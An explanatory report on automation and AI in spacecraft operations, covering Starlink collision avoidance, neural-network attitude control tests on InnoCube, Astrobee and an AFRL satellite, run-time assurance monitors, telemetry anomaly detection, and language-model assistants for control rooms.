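| 2,000 m | About 1 in 83,000 | No | Yes |

The collision probability is lower in the first row than in the middle row because better tracking shows that the satellites will almost certainly miss each other. It is also lower in the last row, where tracking is so poor that the other object could be almost anywhere. A low probability can therefore mean that an encounter is safe or that the object's position is very uncertain. A strict threshold gives some protection against mistaking poor tracking for safety, since even the poorly tracked object in the example triggers a maneuver.

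Estimates of the same collision risk can differ widely. In April 2021, the European Union's tracking service estimated a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage would collide, while other analysts calculated one in fifty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Neither object could maneuver, and they passed without touching.

SpaceX's threshold looks extreme for a single encounter, but a large constellation has a great many of them. If its operator ignored a million encounters that averaged one chance in ten million each, the expected number of collisions would be

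1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1,

or roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one. If the ignored encounters averaged one chance in 100,000, which the usual rule would allow, the expected number would be 10.

### How a Starlink satellite avoids a collision

Every eight hours, the US Space Force compares the planned paths of Starlink satellites with its catalog of other objects. It sends SpaceX a message about each object that will come near a satellite, with the object's predicted position and the uncertainty in that position. SpaceX asks for a wide search around each path, so that a satellite also has data on objects it might meet if it maneuvered. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and other organizations, describes what happens next.

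About every ten minutes, the software on each satellite recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path 48 hours ahead. If the satellite will drift out of its assigned place in the constellation, the software plans a small engine firing and checks the resulting path against the uploaded data. If the collision risk is too high, it changes the path and checks again until it finds a safe one, which it reports to the ground. For satellites in their normal orbits, the software finalizes routine maneuvers 12 hours ahead, and after that only its collision-avoidance part may change the plan.

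The system uses orbital mechanics, a search and a threshold. Hejduk and colleagues describe nothing that requires a neural network, so the system is highly automated but is not AI in the sense of machine learning. An engineer with the same data could repeat the calculation and find out why a satellite moved.

The satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SpaceX's (2026) report to the US Federal Communications Commission. That is an average of one every 76 seconds, far too many for people to review each one carefully. A second-generation satellite makes about 46 a year, and a first-generation one about 36.

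The number of Starlink avoidance maneuvers has risen quickly. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports 50,666 in the six months ending in November 2024 and 144,404 in the next six. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports 148,696 in the half-year after that. The constellation has also grown. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold for maneuvering during this period, which makes it hard to tell how much more dangerous the orbits have become.

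The count also doesn't show how many collisions the system prevented. If all 207,152 maneuvers had responded to a collision risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have led to about 0.06 expected collisions. Some of the risks were surely much higher, but SpaceX's report doesn't break them down. The satellites also make some maneuvers because an object is predicted to pass too close.

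In 22 cases during those six months, a satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended. SpaceX attributes 19 of them to late, inconsistent or inaccurate predictions of the other object's path, three to an outage of the website that delivers the warnings, and none to a mistake in the onboard software. This is SpaceX's own assessment, and few other operators have to publish comparable figures.

### When two careful operators conflict

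The calculation works well if the other object is debris, which can't maneuver, but it can fail if the other object is a satellite that also avoids collisions by itself.

Suppose two satellites are on course to collide at the same altitude. The software on each one calculates that climbing 300 meters would avoid the collision, and checks this against the other's published path. Both climb 300 meters and are on a collision course again. Either maneuver would have been safe if the other satellite had kept to its published path.

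Both satellites could publish their new plans, but the plans might not be checked against each other in time. Starlink satellites typically maneuver within about five hours of settling on a plan, while the Space Force checks for conflicts every eight hours. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two such constellations can't resolve these encounters without a faster way to exchange plans. Agreeing that one satellite will always move isn't enough, because the other might make a routine orbit correction at the same time.

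Coordination can fail even when people are in charge, as it did in 2019. Several days before a Starlink satellite was due to pass Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, SpaceX decided not to move because the collision risk was only 1 in 50,000. The risk then rose to 1 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator from seeing messages about the increase, according to the company's statement in The Space Review. ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters and raised it over the Starlink satellite, as MIT Technology Review's *One of SpaceX's Starlink satellites almost collided with a weather forecasting satellite* (2019) reported. The maneuver worked because only Aeolus moved. If SpaceX had also made a late maneuver without telling ESA, it might have undone the correction.

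Starlink has since automated the job of the operator who missed the messages, but its satellites still depend on other companies' plans. On October 1, 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometers from another satellite. Four and a half hours before the pass, the other satellite maneuvered without warning, and the predicted distance fell to 57 meters. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved far enough to pass at 1 kilometer, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, which summarizes a note SpaceX published in October 2026.

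In August 2026, a similar warning reached a Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before the encounter, too late for it to fire its engine. It turned edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two satellites passed 134 meters apart. SpaceX hasn't shown that the other satellite was automated in either case. Whether it was makes little difference to Starlink's software, which had checked its satellite's path against a plan the other satellite was no longer following.

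SpaceX now tracks nearby objects with its satellites' star trackers, the small cameras that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes this system and argues that waiting for human approval might have made an encounter like the one in October 2025 impossible to avoid. There seems to have been time for a quick human decision in that case, since the satellite had planned its response within about two hours of the other spacecraft's maneuver. In the August case there was no time for a human decision, and automation couldn't move the satellite in time either.

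Operators can avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance whose satellites will move. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, the Starlink satellites do all the avoiding, while NASA announces its maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then follows the announced plan. This has worked, but it prevents NASA's satellites from reacting quickly, and the operators of two large constellations could hardly both insist that the other do the avoiding.

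Today, when satellites from two operators are due to pass close to each other, the operators usually have to settle who moves by phone or email, and a maneuver can take several days to arrange. NASA and SpaceX have tested a faster method with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also maneuver automatically. Both sides send their planned paths to a shared screening service, which returns warnings quickly and lets one side accept responsibility for moving. According to NASA, Starling accepted responsibility, planned its own maneuver and resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

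A service like this only works for operators that use it. SpaceX counted about 650 maneuvering satellites from other operators that Starlink satellites encountered in 2026, and operators shared planned paths for only around half of them. Over six months, it counted some 164,000 approaches less than four hours after an unannounced maneuver. Most were probably harmless, but the Starlink satellites would not have had the information to react if one of those maneuvers had put them in danger. SpaceX has an interest in blaming other operators, though it acknowledges that some would like to share their plans but can't get permission from their governments.

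## Can a neural network steer a spacecraft, and what keeps it within safe limits?

Once software has chosen a target or an avoidance maneuver, a controller has to turn or move the spacecraft. In 2025 and 2026, neural networks did this in tests on two small satellites and on a flying robot inside the International Space Station. The networks completed most of their maneuvers, but no test lasted longer than about one orbit of the Earth. Because a network can fail in ways nobody foresaw, engineers develop run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted program that monitors the network during flight and overrides unsafe commands.

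### From a measured error to a command

Many satellites turn with reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the satellite turns the other way. The controller sets how hard to drive each wheel, based on how far the satellite is from its target orientation.

The usual method, proportional-derivative (PD) control, needs only a short formula. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, give the one used on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. For a small turn around one axis, it is roughly

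torque = −k₁ × sin(θ ÷ 2) − k₂ × ω,

where θ is the error in the satellite's angle, ω its rate of turn in radians per second, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that engineers tuned by hand, 0.00399 and 0.0149. If InnoCube is 10 degrees off and not turning, the first term gives a torque of 0.35 millinewton-meters toward the target. Once the satellite is turning toward the target at 1 degree per second, the second term takes away 0.26 and leaves a gentle push of 0.09. At 1.5 degrees per second the second term is the larger one, so the wheel starts to brake the turn.

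Thrusters are harder to control this way because they are either on or off, and even their shortest pulse has a noticeable effect. Controllers therefore usually fire a thruster only when the error passes a threshold.

Engineers can analyze such rules mathematically before flight, which is a strong reason to use them on expensive spacecraft. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, argue that these rules limit performance. Engineers turn large spacecraft cautiously to allow for flexible solar panels and sloshing fuel, so a big turn can take tens of minutes or even hours. People also have to plan the more complicated movements. For a planned US spacecraft that will repair satellites with two robotic arms, an expert needs hours to days to prepare and check a single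 operation. The team, at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), hopes that engineers will be able to train a network for a new task in minutes or hours.

### Learning from simulated trials

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to turn an error into a command by practicing in a simulation, rather than using a formula written by a person. Its commands are nearly random at first, and a reward function scores the result of each one. A training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make commands that scored better than expected more likely.

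InnoCube's network takes in 39 numbers, including the satellite's orientation error, its rate of turn and the speeds of its wheels. Most of them come in pairs, one from the current second and one from the second before, so that the input includes how the values are changing. The network outputs three torques, one for each wheel. The table shows the reward for one second in different situations, before penalties for turning fast or changing commands abruptly.

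| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| 90° off target, error shrinking | 0.12 |
| 20° off target, error shrinking | 0.90 |
| 20° off target, error growing faster and faster | −1.10 |
| 0.5° off target, not turning | About 12 |
| Exactly on target, not turning | 21 |

The network therefore gets by far the most reward if it comes within 1 degree, stops and stays there. The penalty for abrupt changes is there because a network can score well in unintended ways, here by switching the wheels back and forth between extremes.

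The final round of training took a billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flying at one command per second. The finished network takes up about 105 kilobytes, and the satellite's small processor needs 38 milliseconds to calculate each command. The network does not learn further in orbit.

### InnoCube and Astrobee

InnoCube's network first controlled the satellite on October 30, 2025. It took 114 seconds to bring the error below 1 degree on all three axes, then held it there for more than four and a half minutes, until the end of the recorded maneuver. The team then retrained the network to respect new limits on how fast the satellite may turn and tested it again in December. On December 17, after one shorter turn, it made the same large turn six times and settled within 1 degree every time. After settling, its average error on any axis never exceeded 0.13 degrees, and its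 largest momentary error was 0.91 degrees.

InnoCube's PD controller got within 1 degree in only three of seven maneuvers in a similar test. In a more varied set of six turns, the network succeeded in all six and the PD controller in two. These results don't show that networks are generally more accurate than PD controllers, because nobody had tuned this one for precision. InnoCube's original mission required pointing accuracy no finer than 17 degrees, and Djebko and colleagues present the PD controller's results only as context. The PD controller also moved the wheels more smoothly than the network did.

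All of these errors are relative to the satellite's own gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the software worked out its orientation by adding up the turn rates the gyroscopes measured. If the gyroscopes drifted, the satellite would turn slowly away from its target while the recorded error stayed near zero. The test shows that the network can control the wheels, but not how accurately the satellite pointed at anything in the sky.

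NRL had tested a network five months earlier on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimeters wide that NASA uses inside the space station. Astrobee moves by blowing air with fans, so its controller has to set its position as well as its orientation. The network takes in the errors in position and orientation, along with the robot's speed and rate of turn, and outputs a force and a torque. During training it earned points for getting closer to the goal and lost points for moving fast. NRL developed the network in a three-month sprint, according to GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*.

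On May 27, 2025, the network had about seven minutes to carry out eight maneuvers. It undocked the robot, turned it 20 degrees each way and moved it half a meter, but the first attempt to dock again failed. The robot's position error grew past a set limit, and its software switched automatically to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot even though the link to the ground dropped out.

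Chapin and colleagues suspect that Astrobee's estimate of its position was wrong in the first attempt, but they could not establish the cause. They plot the network's errors without giving an overall accuracy figure, and acknowledge that it performed worse than the standard controller. In a simulation of the station, for example, the network overshot slightly and let the robot rotate when it should have moved straight. Its errors still stayed within Astrobee's normal limits for a successful move.

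### Using a network only for the first guess

A Stanford team tested a more cautious design on Astrobee on February 13, 2025. It used the same kind of trajectory optimizer as OrbitTAMP. This kind of optimizer starts from a guessed path, normally a straight line. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) trained a network on about 13,000 solved problems to supply a better guess.

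The network takes in the start, the goal and the shape of an obstacle, and produces a rough path made of smooth curves. The optimizer then refines this path, enforcing speed and thrust limits and a minimum distance from obstacles. The robot flew 18 trajectories around virtual obstacles and through open space. The team tried each problem with both kinds of guess, and the table shows the average time the optimizer took.

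| Type of movement | Starting from a simple guess | Starting from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The last row shows why this design is easier to trust than NRL's. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network often drew a path straight through them, and the optimizer had to repair it, which added about a second and a half. If a network makes the same kind of mistake while driving the fans directly, the robot moves toward the obstacle unless something else stops it.

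The guess can still affect the result. Banerjee and colleagues say that both starting points led to the same final trajectory, but on average, starting from the network's guess lowered the robot's control effort by about a third with familiar obstacles and raised it by 12 percent with unfamiliar ones. The guess may sometimes have led the optimizer around the other side of an obstacle. A bad guess could also matter if the robot had to react quickly and the optimizer ran out of time. The optimizer keeps only the planned path clear of obstacles, not the path the robot actually takes. Astrobee lost track of its position in parts of the station with few visual features, so the team had to choose the test area carefully and keep an operator ready to take over.

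### A satellite that had to avoid the Sun

In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of another small satellite during a single orbit. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) called this the first time AI had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, but InnoCube's network had done so nine months earlier. In August, SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reported another in-orbit test, by two US companies.

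Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that AFRL's network had to balance keeping a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction against keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network chose a series of orientations, and the satellite's existing control system drove the wheels to turn the satellite to each one.

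The sensor had to point within 30 degrees of the target and stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. No orientation meets both requirements if the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction. As the Sun approached during the test, the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor was more than 30 degrees from the target, but it never came within 45 degrees of the Sun.

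The team also tested a watchdog, a program that uses the activity inside the network to predict how well the network will perform. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor left the permitted range around the target. The result is promising, but it comes from one case. The Sun's path is also predictable, so a simple geometric calculation might have given as much warning. According to AFRL (2026), the watchdog and a set of run-time assurance programs ran only in shadow mode, meaning the satellite recorded their decisions without carrying them out. The network therefore avoided the Sun without their help, and the flight did not test whether they could have taken control safely.

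### The gap between simulation and flight

A network trained only in simulation learns to control the simulated spacecraft, which is never quite the same as the real one. Networks usually cope well with situations that lie between their training examples and badly with situations outside that range, such as Stanford's unfamiliar obstacles.

Engineers try to close this gap by slightly varying each simulated trial, so that the real spacecraft is likely to fall within the range the network trained on. For InnoCube, the simulation varied the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning) by up to 15 percent. The real values were within 2.5 percent of the design. The team also measured sensor noise in a cold vacuum chamber and increased it by 20 percent for training. NRL randomized Astrobee's goals and, in some of the training, its mass.

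This method covers only the differences that engineers think to vary. InnoCube's wheels had problems that weren't in the simulation. After being switched on, each wheel didn't respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. The wheels also responded poorly at low speeds, and their speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The network still reached its targets, but the seven maneuvers on December 17 took an average of 66 seconds each, compared with 34 seconds when the team repeated them in simulation.

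Random variation in training may explain only part of this success. Any controller that remeasures and corrects the error every second can recover from a wheel that starts late. Nobody flew a network trained without the variations, so the flights don't show how much they helped.

AFRL's team relied more on testing in stages. It ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the network on the satellite's type of processor, and finally eight that also included a copy of the satellite's attitude control hardware. In the processor tests, the team found two problems, either of which could have spoiled the flight. The orientation commands were calculated incorrectly, and the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

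After the flight, the team repeated the test in simulation, and the simulated orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the real one. The largest differences came just after big turns. The close match shows that the models of the satellite were good. But these simulations used the satellite's actual starting state, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand, so the forecasts available before the flight were less exact.

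### Run-time assurance

A reward function can discourage a dangerous action but can't forbid it. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) describes a training setup for spacecraft docking in which the network loses 0.01 points at every step for each meter per second above a speed limit. A network might still learn to speed if doing so earned more points than it lost. Mathematical proofs about what a network will do still work only for small problems over short times. Run-time assurance avoids this difficulty by checking each command before the spacecraft carries it out, whatever produced the command.

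A neural network that steers a spacecraft needs a monitor to predict whether the spacecraft will stay within its limits, and a rule for what to do if it won't. The simplest rule is to switch to a trusted backup controller. InnoCube's version, called the Safety Cage, would turn the network off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. The satellite would then drift without using its wheels, which is safe because the solar panels on all of its long sides keep it powered as it tumbles. The Safety Cage was never triggered. Astrobee's switch to NASA's controller is the only case in these tests in which a backup took over from a network.

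The alternative is to change the command as little as possible. At each step, the program looks for the command closest to the one the network wanted that still satisfies the safety conditions:

minimize |command − wanted command|², subject to the safety conditions.

This interferes less with the mission and can handle several limits at once, but it takes more computation and needs access to the low-level commands. AFRL's network chose only orientations. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety program working at that level can't directly limit torques or turn rates, so it has to intervene earlier than necessary.

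### A speed limit for docking

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested both rules in simulation on a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another one. The closer it gets, the slower it has to fly:

maximum speed = 0.2 m/s + 4n × distance,

where n is the rate at which the target orbits the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit in 102 minutes. For a spacecraft 100 meters away, the limit is

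0.2 + 4 × 0.001027 × 100 ≈ 0.61 m/s.

The speed limit is 0.24 m/s at 10 meters and 0.2 m/s at contact. Later work on the same problem, including *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), uses 2n instead of 4n, which lowers the limit at 100 meters to 0.41 m/s. The choice depends partly on the "parking orbits" the spacecraft can retreat to, which are closed loops around the target that it can follow without using fuel. The stricter limit allows the flattest loops at any size, and the looser one also allows many tilted loops.

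Suppose the 12 kg spacecraft is 100 meters from its target and approaching at 0.60 m/s when the network commands full thrust toward the target. The thrusters can deliver 1 newton in each direction, so in one second the spacecraft would gain 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083 m/s and reach 0.68 m/s, which is over the limit of 0.61 m/s.

A program that switches would reject this command and hand over to the backup, which could guide the spacecraft to a parking orbit. A program that makes the smallest change works with the margin between the speed and the limit, here 0.011 m/s. It lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the margin may shrink by at most a tenth of its size per second (an invented value), it may lose 0.0011 m/s in the next second. But the limit itself falls by 0.0025 m/s in that second, because the spacecraft is getting closer. So the spacecraft has to slow down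 by about 0.0014 m/s. Leaving orbital motion aside, this takes

12 kg × 0.0014 m/s² ≈ 0.017 newtons

of braking, less than 2 percent of the available thrust. The program replaces the full thrust forward with this gentle braking, and the approach continues.

Dunlap and colleagues started their simulated spacecraft nearly 10 kilometers away with an aggressive controller that did not account for the limits. The spacecraft broke the limits without run-time assurance, but all four versions of run-time assurance they tried kept it safe. One version that switched between controllers did so rapidly, which would be undesirable on real hardware. The versions that changed the controller's commands as little as possible were smoother. When the limit was a simple formula, computing the smallest change took about three times as long as switching. Versions that simulated the backup controller's path at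 each step took 11 to 13 times as long as the quickest version, and they simulated only five seconds ahead.

### When run-time assurance can't help

The speed limit protects the spacecraft only if the sensors measure its distance and speed accurately. If a faulty sensor reads 150 meters when the real distance is 100, the program calculates a limit of 0.82 m/s and permits an approach a third faster than it should. If the network uses the same sensor, its command will be based on the same wrong distance and will pass the safety check. A separate sensor for the safety check would help, but it would add weight and use more power.

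The model of the spacecraft also has to be accurate. The example assumes that the thrusters deliver 1 newton when commanded. If one does not respond for 20 seconds, as sometimes happened with InnoCube's wheels, a spacecraft moving at the speed limit 100 meters from its target will travel about 12 meters before it begins to brake.

Dunlap and colleagues' proof that the thrusters are strong enough to keep the spacecraft within the speed limit contains a mistake. Its condition compares thrust in newtons with the required acceleration, without dividing by the mass. At 100 meters this is harmless, since the spacecraft needs to accelerate at no more than 0.004 m/s² and can reach 0.083. At 10 kilometers, the largest distance they allow, the condition requires 0.29 m/s², more than three times what the thrusters can deliver. A second limit of 10 m/s along each axis prevents the very high speeds that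 produce that figure, so the spacecraft may still be safe, but the published condition doesn't prove that it is.

Sometimes no safe command is left. If the spacecraft is 5 meters from contact and approaching at 1 m/s, it needs

1² ÷ (2 × 0.083) ≈ 6 meters

to stop, so even full braking ends in a collision at about 0.4 m/s, twice the permitted docking speed. Run-time assurance has to act before the spacecraft gets into such a state, and it can't do so if someone switches it on too late or a fault pushes the spacecraft there suddenly. Limits can also conflict, as AFRL's two pointing requirements do when the Sun is close to the target. Engineers then have to decide in advance which one the program should give up.

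The backup also has to suit the situation. InnoCube can turn off its wheels and wait in something like safe mode, but if a spacecraft drifting toward another at half a meter per second does the same, the two will collide.

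## Can AI detect and repair faults, or advise the people who do?

A safety program can protect a spacecraft only while the sensors and thrusters work as expected, so people or software must detect when they don't. On most missions, simple software compares telemetry with fixed limits, and engineers on Earth work out what an alarm means. Learned models can catch faults even when telemetry stays within those limits, and language models can help engineers find the right page of a manual. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge wants to go much further and fly a mission without any commands from Earth.

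### Fixed limits and learned models

To set a fixed limit, an engineer chooses the lowest and highest acceptable values for a measurement. A battery might have to stay between 0 and 30 °C (invented figures). If several readings in a row fall outside the range, the software raises an alarm. This takes almost no computing power, and an engineer can always see why the alarm went off.

However, many faults never cross a limit. Suppose the battery normally cools to 12 °C whenever the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. One day it stays at 19 °C because a heater is stuck on. That is well within the limits, so no alarm goes off, even though the heater is draining the battery.

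A learned model could catch this. Engineers train a neural network on months of telemetry from a healthy spacecraft, until it can predict each reading from earlier ones and from the commands the spacecraft has received. In flight, the software calculates

error = |measured value − predicted value|

and raises an alarm if the error is much larger than usual. If the network predicts 12 °C and is normally right to within a degree, an error of 7 degrees stands out. This method doesn't need examples of faults, which is a big advantage because healthy spacecraft provide few of them.

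But the network detects only unusual behavior, not harm, so a new operating mode or an unusually long eclipse can also trigger an alarm. Engineers can retrain the network on recent data to stop such alarms, but if a bearing has been wearing out slowly, the retrained network may treat the wear as normal.

Advanced Space (2024) announced that it had successfully tested a network of this general kind on CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft at the Moon. The network looks for navigation problems, such as small accelerations that could push the spacecraft off course. Advanced Space uploaded it after CAPSTONE had finished its primary mission, when a failure would have mattered less. The test is stronger evidence that such a network can run in flight than that operators could rely on its alarms.

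### When false alarms bury the real fault

Reliable alarms are hard to achieve because faults are so rare. Suppose a monitoring program divides the telemetry from 1,000 sensors into windows of about 14 minutes each. That makes roughly 100,000 windows a day. If the program wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the healthy ones, it produces

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day.

Now suppose a real fault occurs once every ten days and shows up in a single window, and the program catches 90 percent of such faults. Over ten days, engineers would receive about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones. The chance that an alarm is real would be 0.9 ÷ 1,000.9, or less than one in a thousand. Although the program classifies 99.9 percent of windows correctly, the engineers would soon stop looking at its alarms.

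The program could raise an alarm only after two suspicious windows in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to 100,000 × 0.001² = 0.1 a day. But they usually aren't. If one window looks odd because the satellite is doing something new, the next one probably will too. The rule would also delay each alarm by another 14 minutes, and the program would miss any fault that shows up in only one window.

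ESA published a benchmark for this problem in 2024. It contains real telemetry from three ESA missions, two of which are used for scoring, with labels that mark the known anomalies. It measures whether a method finds each anomaly, whether it points to the right sensors and how promptly it raises the alarm. The main score, called F0.5, combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of faults found) and gives more weight to precision:

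F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall).

The table applies this formula to three hypothetical detectors over a period with ten real faults. The last detector is the program from the example above, running for 100 days.

| Faults found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1 | 86% | 60% | 0.79 |
| 9 of 10 | 9 | 50% | 90% | 0.55 |
| 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 90% | 0.001 |

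The first detector ranks higher even though it misses four faults. That is a reasonable choice for a program that works alongside fixed limits, which will catch some of the faults it misses. It would be a worse choice if the program were the spacecraft's only protection.

When ESA released the benchmark, it concluded from tests of typical algorithms that operators needed new approaches. Those tests are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to how the best methods score now.

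### Assistants in the control room

After an alarm, an engineer has to find out what it means and which procedure applies, and the answer may be in a very long document. ESA's early design reports typically run to 200 or 300 pages each, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026). At the German Space Operations Center, where operators have to react quickly to unexpected events, researchers have evaluated language models as a faster way to look up information.

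A language model by itself knows little about any particular spacecraft. Control-room assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents to read before it answers. The software first cuts the manuals into short passages. It turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks why the current in a reaction wheel is rising, the software turns the question into a vector too and compares it with each passage:

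similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| |p|),

where q is the vector for the question and p the one for the passage. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The software gives the most similar passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Some systems add a reranker, a slower program that rereads the selected passages and puts the most relevant ones first.

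Belo and colleagues tested these steps separately. They compared BM25, an older formula that looks for matching words, with eight neural networks for finding passages. BM25 did about as well as the best network, but the test favored it. The researchers had built their list of correct passages from the 100 that BM25 ranked highest for each question, so a network got no credit for finding a good passage outside that 100.

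Reranking helped somewhat. With short passages, it raised the share of highly relevant ones among the top three from 42.5 to 48.4 percent, as judged by another language model, and cut the share of completely irrelevant ones from 1.5 to 0.7 percent.

To test the answers, the team used 60 questions that ESA had written about its missions. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, got 56 right when it had documents to read and only 3 right when it didn't. But the researchers always gave it the correct passage, along with four irrelevant ones, so the 56 shows how well the model reads rather than how well a complete assistant would work. If the search step found the right passage 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), the assistant would answer about

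0.8 × 56/60 + 0.2 × 3/60 ≈ 76 percent

of the questions correctly.

The four errors show how the documents can cause mistakes. One question was about the size of the solar array on ATHENA, a planned X-ray observatory. The passage gave the size, 30 square meters, but didn't name the spacecraft, and the model replied that the text did not mention ATHENA. The researchers counted this as wrong, but it might be the best answer in a control room that operates several similar satellites, where using a procedure for the wrong one could do harm. Adding the mission's name to every passage would probably prevent this kind of error.

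A more worrying mistake came when the model was asked which organizations had supported a study and named the ones that had requested and paid for it. An operator may stop looking after getting a plausible wrong answer like this, but would keep looking if the model gave no answer.

The questions also concerned fixed facts, such as launch dates and sizes. Explaining a live alarm is harder because the assistant has to combine a procedure with what the spacecraft is doing at that moment. Boeing has built a prototype that would do some of this on the spacecraft, using a small open model to write plain-language summaries and alerts for operators. Boeing's engineers are still working on its reliability and the safety rules it would need.

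Much mission data is too sensitive to send to a commercial cloud service, so Belo and colleagues tested only open models that a control center can run on its own computers. Even the small model did well when given the right page.

### Three models choose what to do

In a separate test, language models had to choose the response to a fault themselves. In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave three open models ten invented anomalies. Most concerned spacecraft, but they included a failure on an underwater minesweeper. Each description gave the communication delay, the time before the situation became critical, some measurements and a fixed list of options. The models had to pick one option and state their confidence between 0 and 1.

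| Model or rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% |
| Qwen3-A22B | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% |
| Always choose the most cautious option | 0% |

With only ten cases, a model that gets eight right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

A bigger problem, shown in the last row, is that the most cautious option was never the right answer. On real missions, going into safe mode is often the best response to a fault that nobody understands yet, so the test can't show whether the models would recognize such a case.

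In one scenario, 100 tiny satellites near Jupiter shared a radio channel by taking turns in 18-millisecond slots. One satellite's clock had started to drift. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct it immediately, with a confidence of 0.92. But the correction would have taken eight minutes and lost more science than it saved, so the right choice was to accept the drift. The researchers suggest giving the models tables of mission data so that they can weigh such trade-offs, but they haven't tested this yet.

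DeepSeek made a potentially more dangerous mistake. In a scenario about a buoy on a sea on Saturn's moon Titan, it repeatedly chose to continue all scientific work even though the buoy had 10 percent less power than it needed.

The models' stated confidence would not have helped anyone catch these errors, because it averaged 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones. A rule that let a model act only when its confidence was above 0.9 would have allowed the needless clock correction. De Curtò and colleagues recommend a majority vote, but that would also have failed, because two of the three models were wrong about the clock. Asking the same model several times wouldn't have helped much either, because it nearly always repeated its answer.

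The models also ran on a cloud service, where they took 1.96 seconds per answer on average. The researchers consider this fast enough for a spacecraft computer with a limit of 2 seconds, but with an average that close to the limit, some answers probably exceeded it. Speed in a data center is also weak evidence of speed on a radiation-hardened processor. Just storing a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual 2 bytes per parameter.

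Much stronger models than these three exist, so the scores probably understate what a language model could do today. But the strongest models generally need even more computing power, which makes them harder to fit on a spacecraft.

### AstroForge's Solo

AstroForge plans to put a neural network in charge of a whole spacecraft. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company announced the system, called Solo, in September 2026. Solo is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but reads measurements from about 2,500 sensors instead of text. It sits above conventional control code, which still operates the hardware.

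A transformer can learn how different measurements depend on one another, for example that a wheel normally draws more current when it is cold. Engineers could write such rules by hand for a few important pairs of sensors, but 2,500 sensors form about 3.1 million pairs. The conventional code beneath Solo could also limit the damage from a bad decision, depending on which of Solo's requests it rejects.

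Solo is supposed to fly first on DeepSpace-2, in shadow mode, with no control over the spacecraft. A second mission, Autonomy-1, is meant to fly in 2027 and receive no commands after it separates from its rocket.

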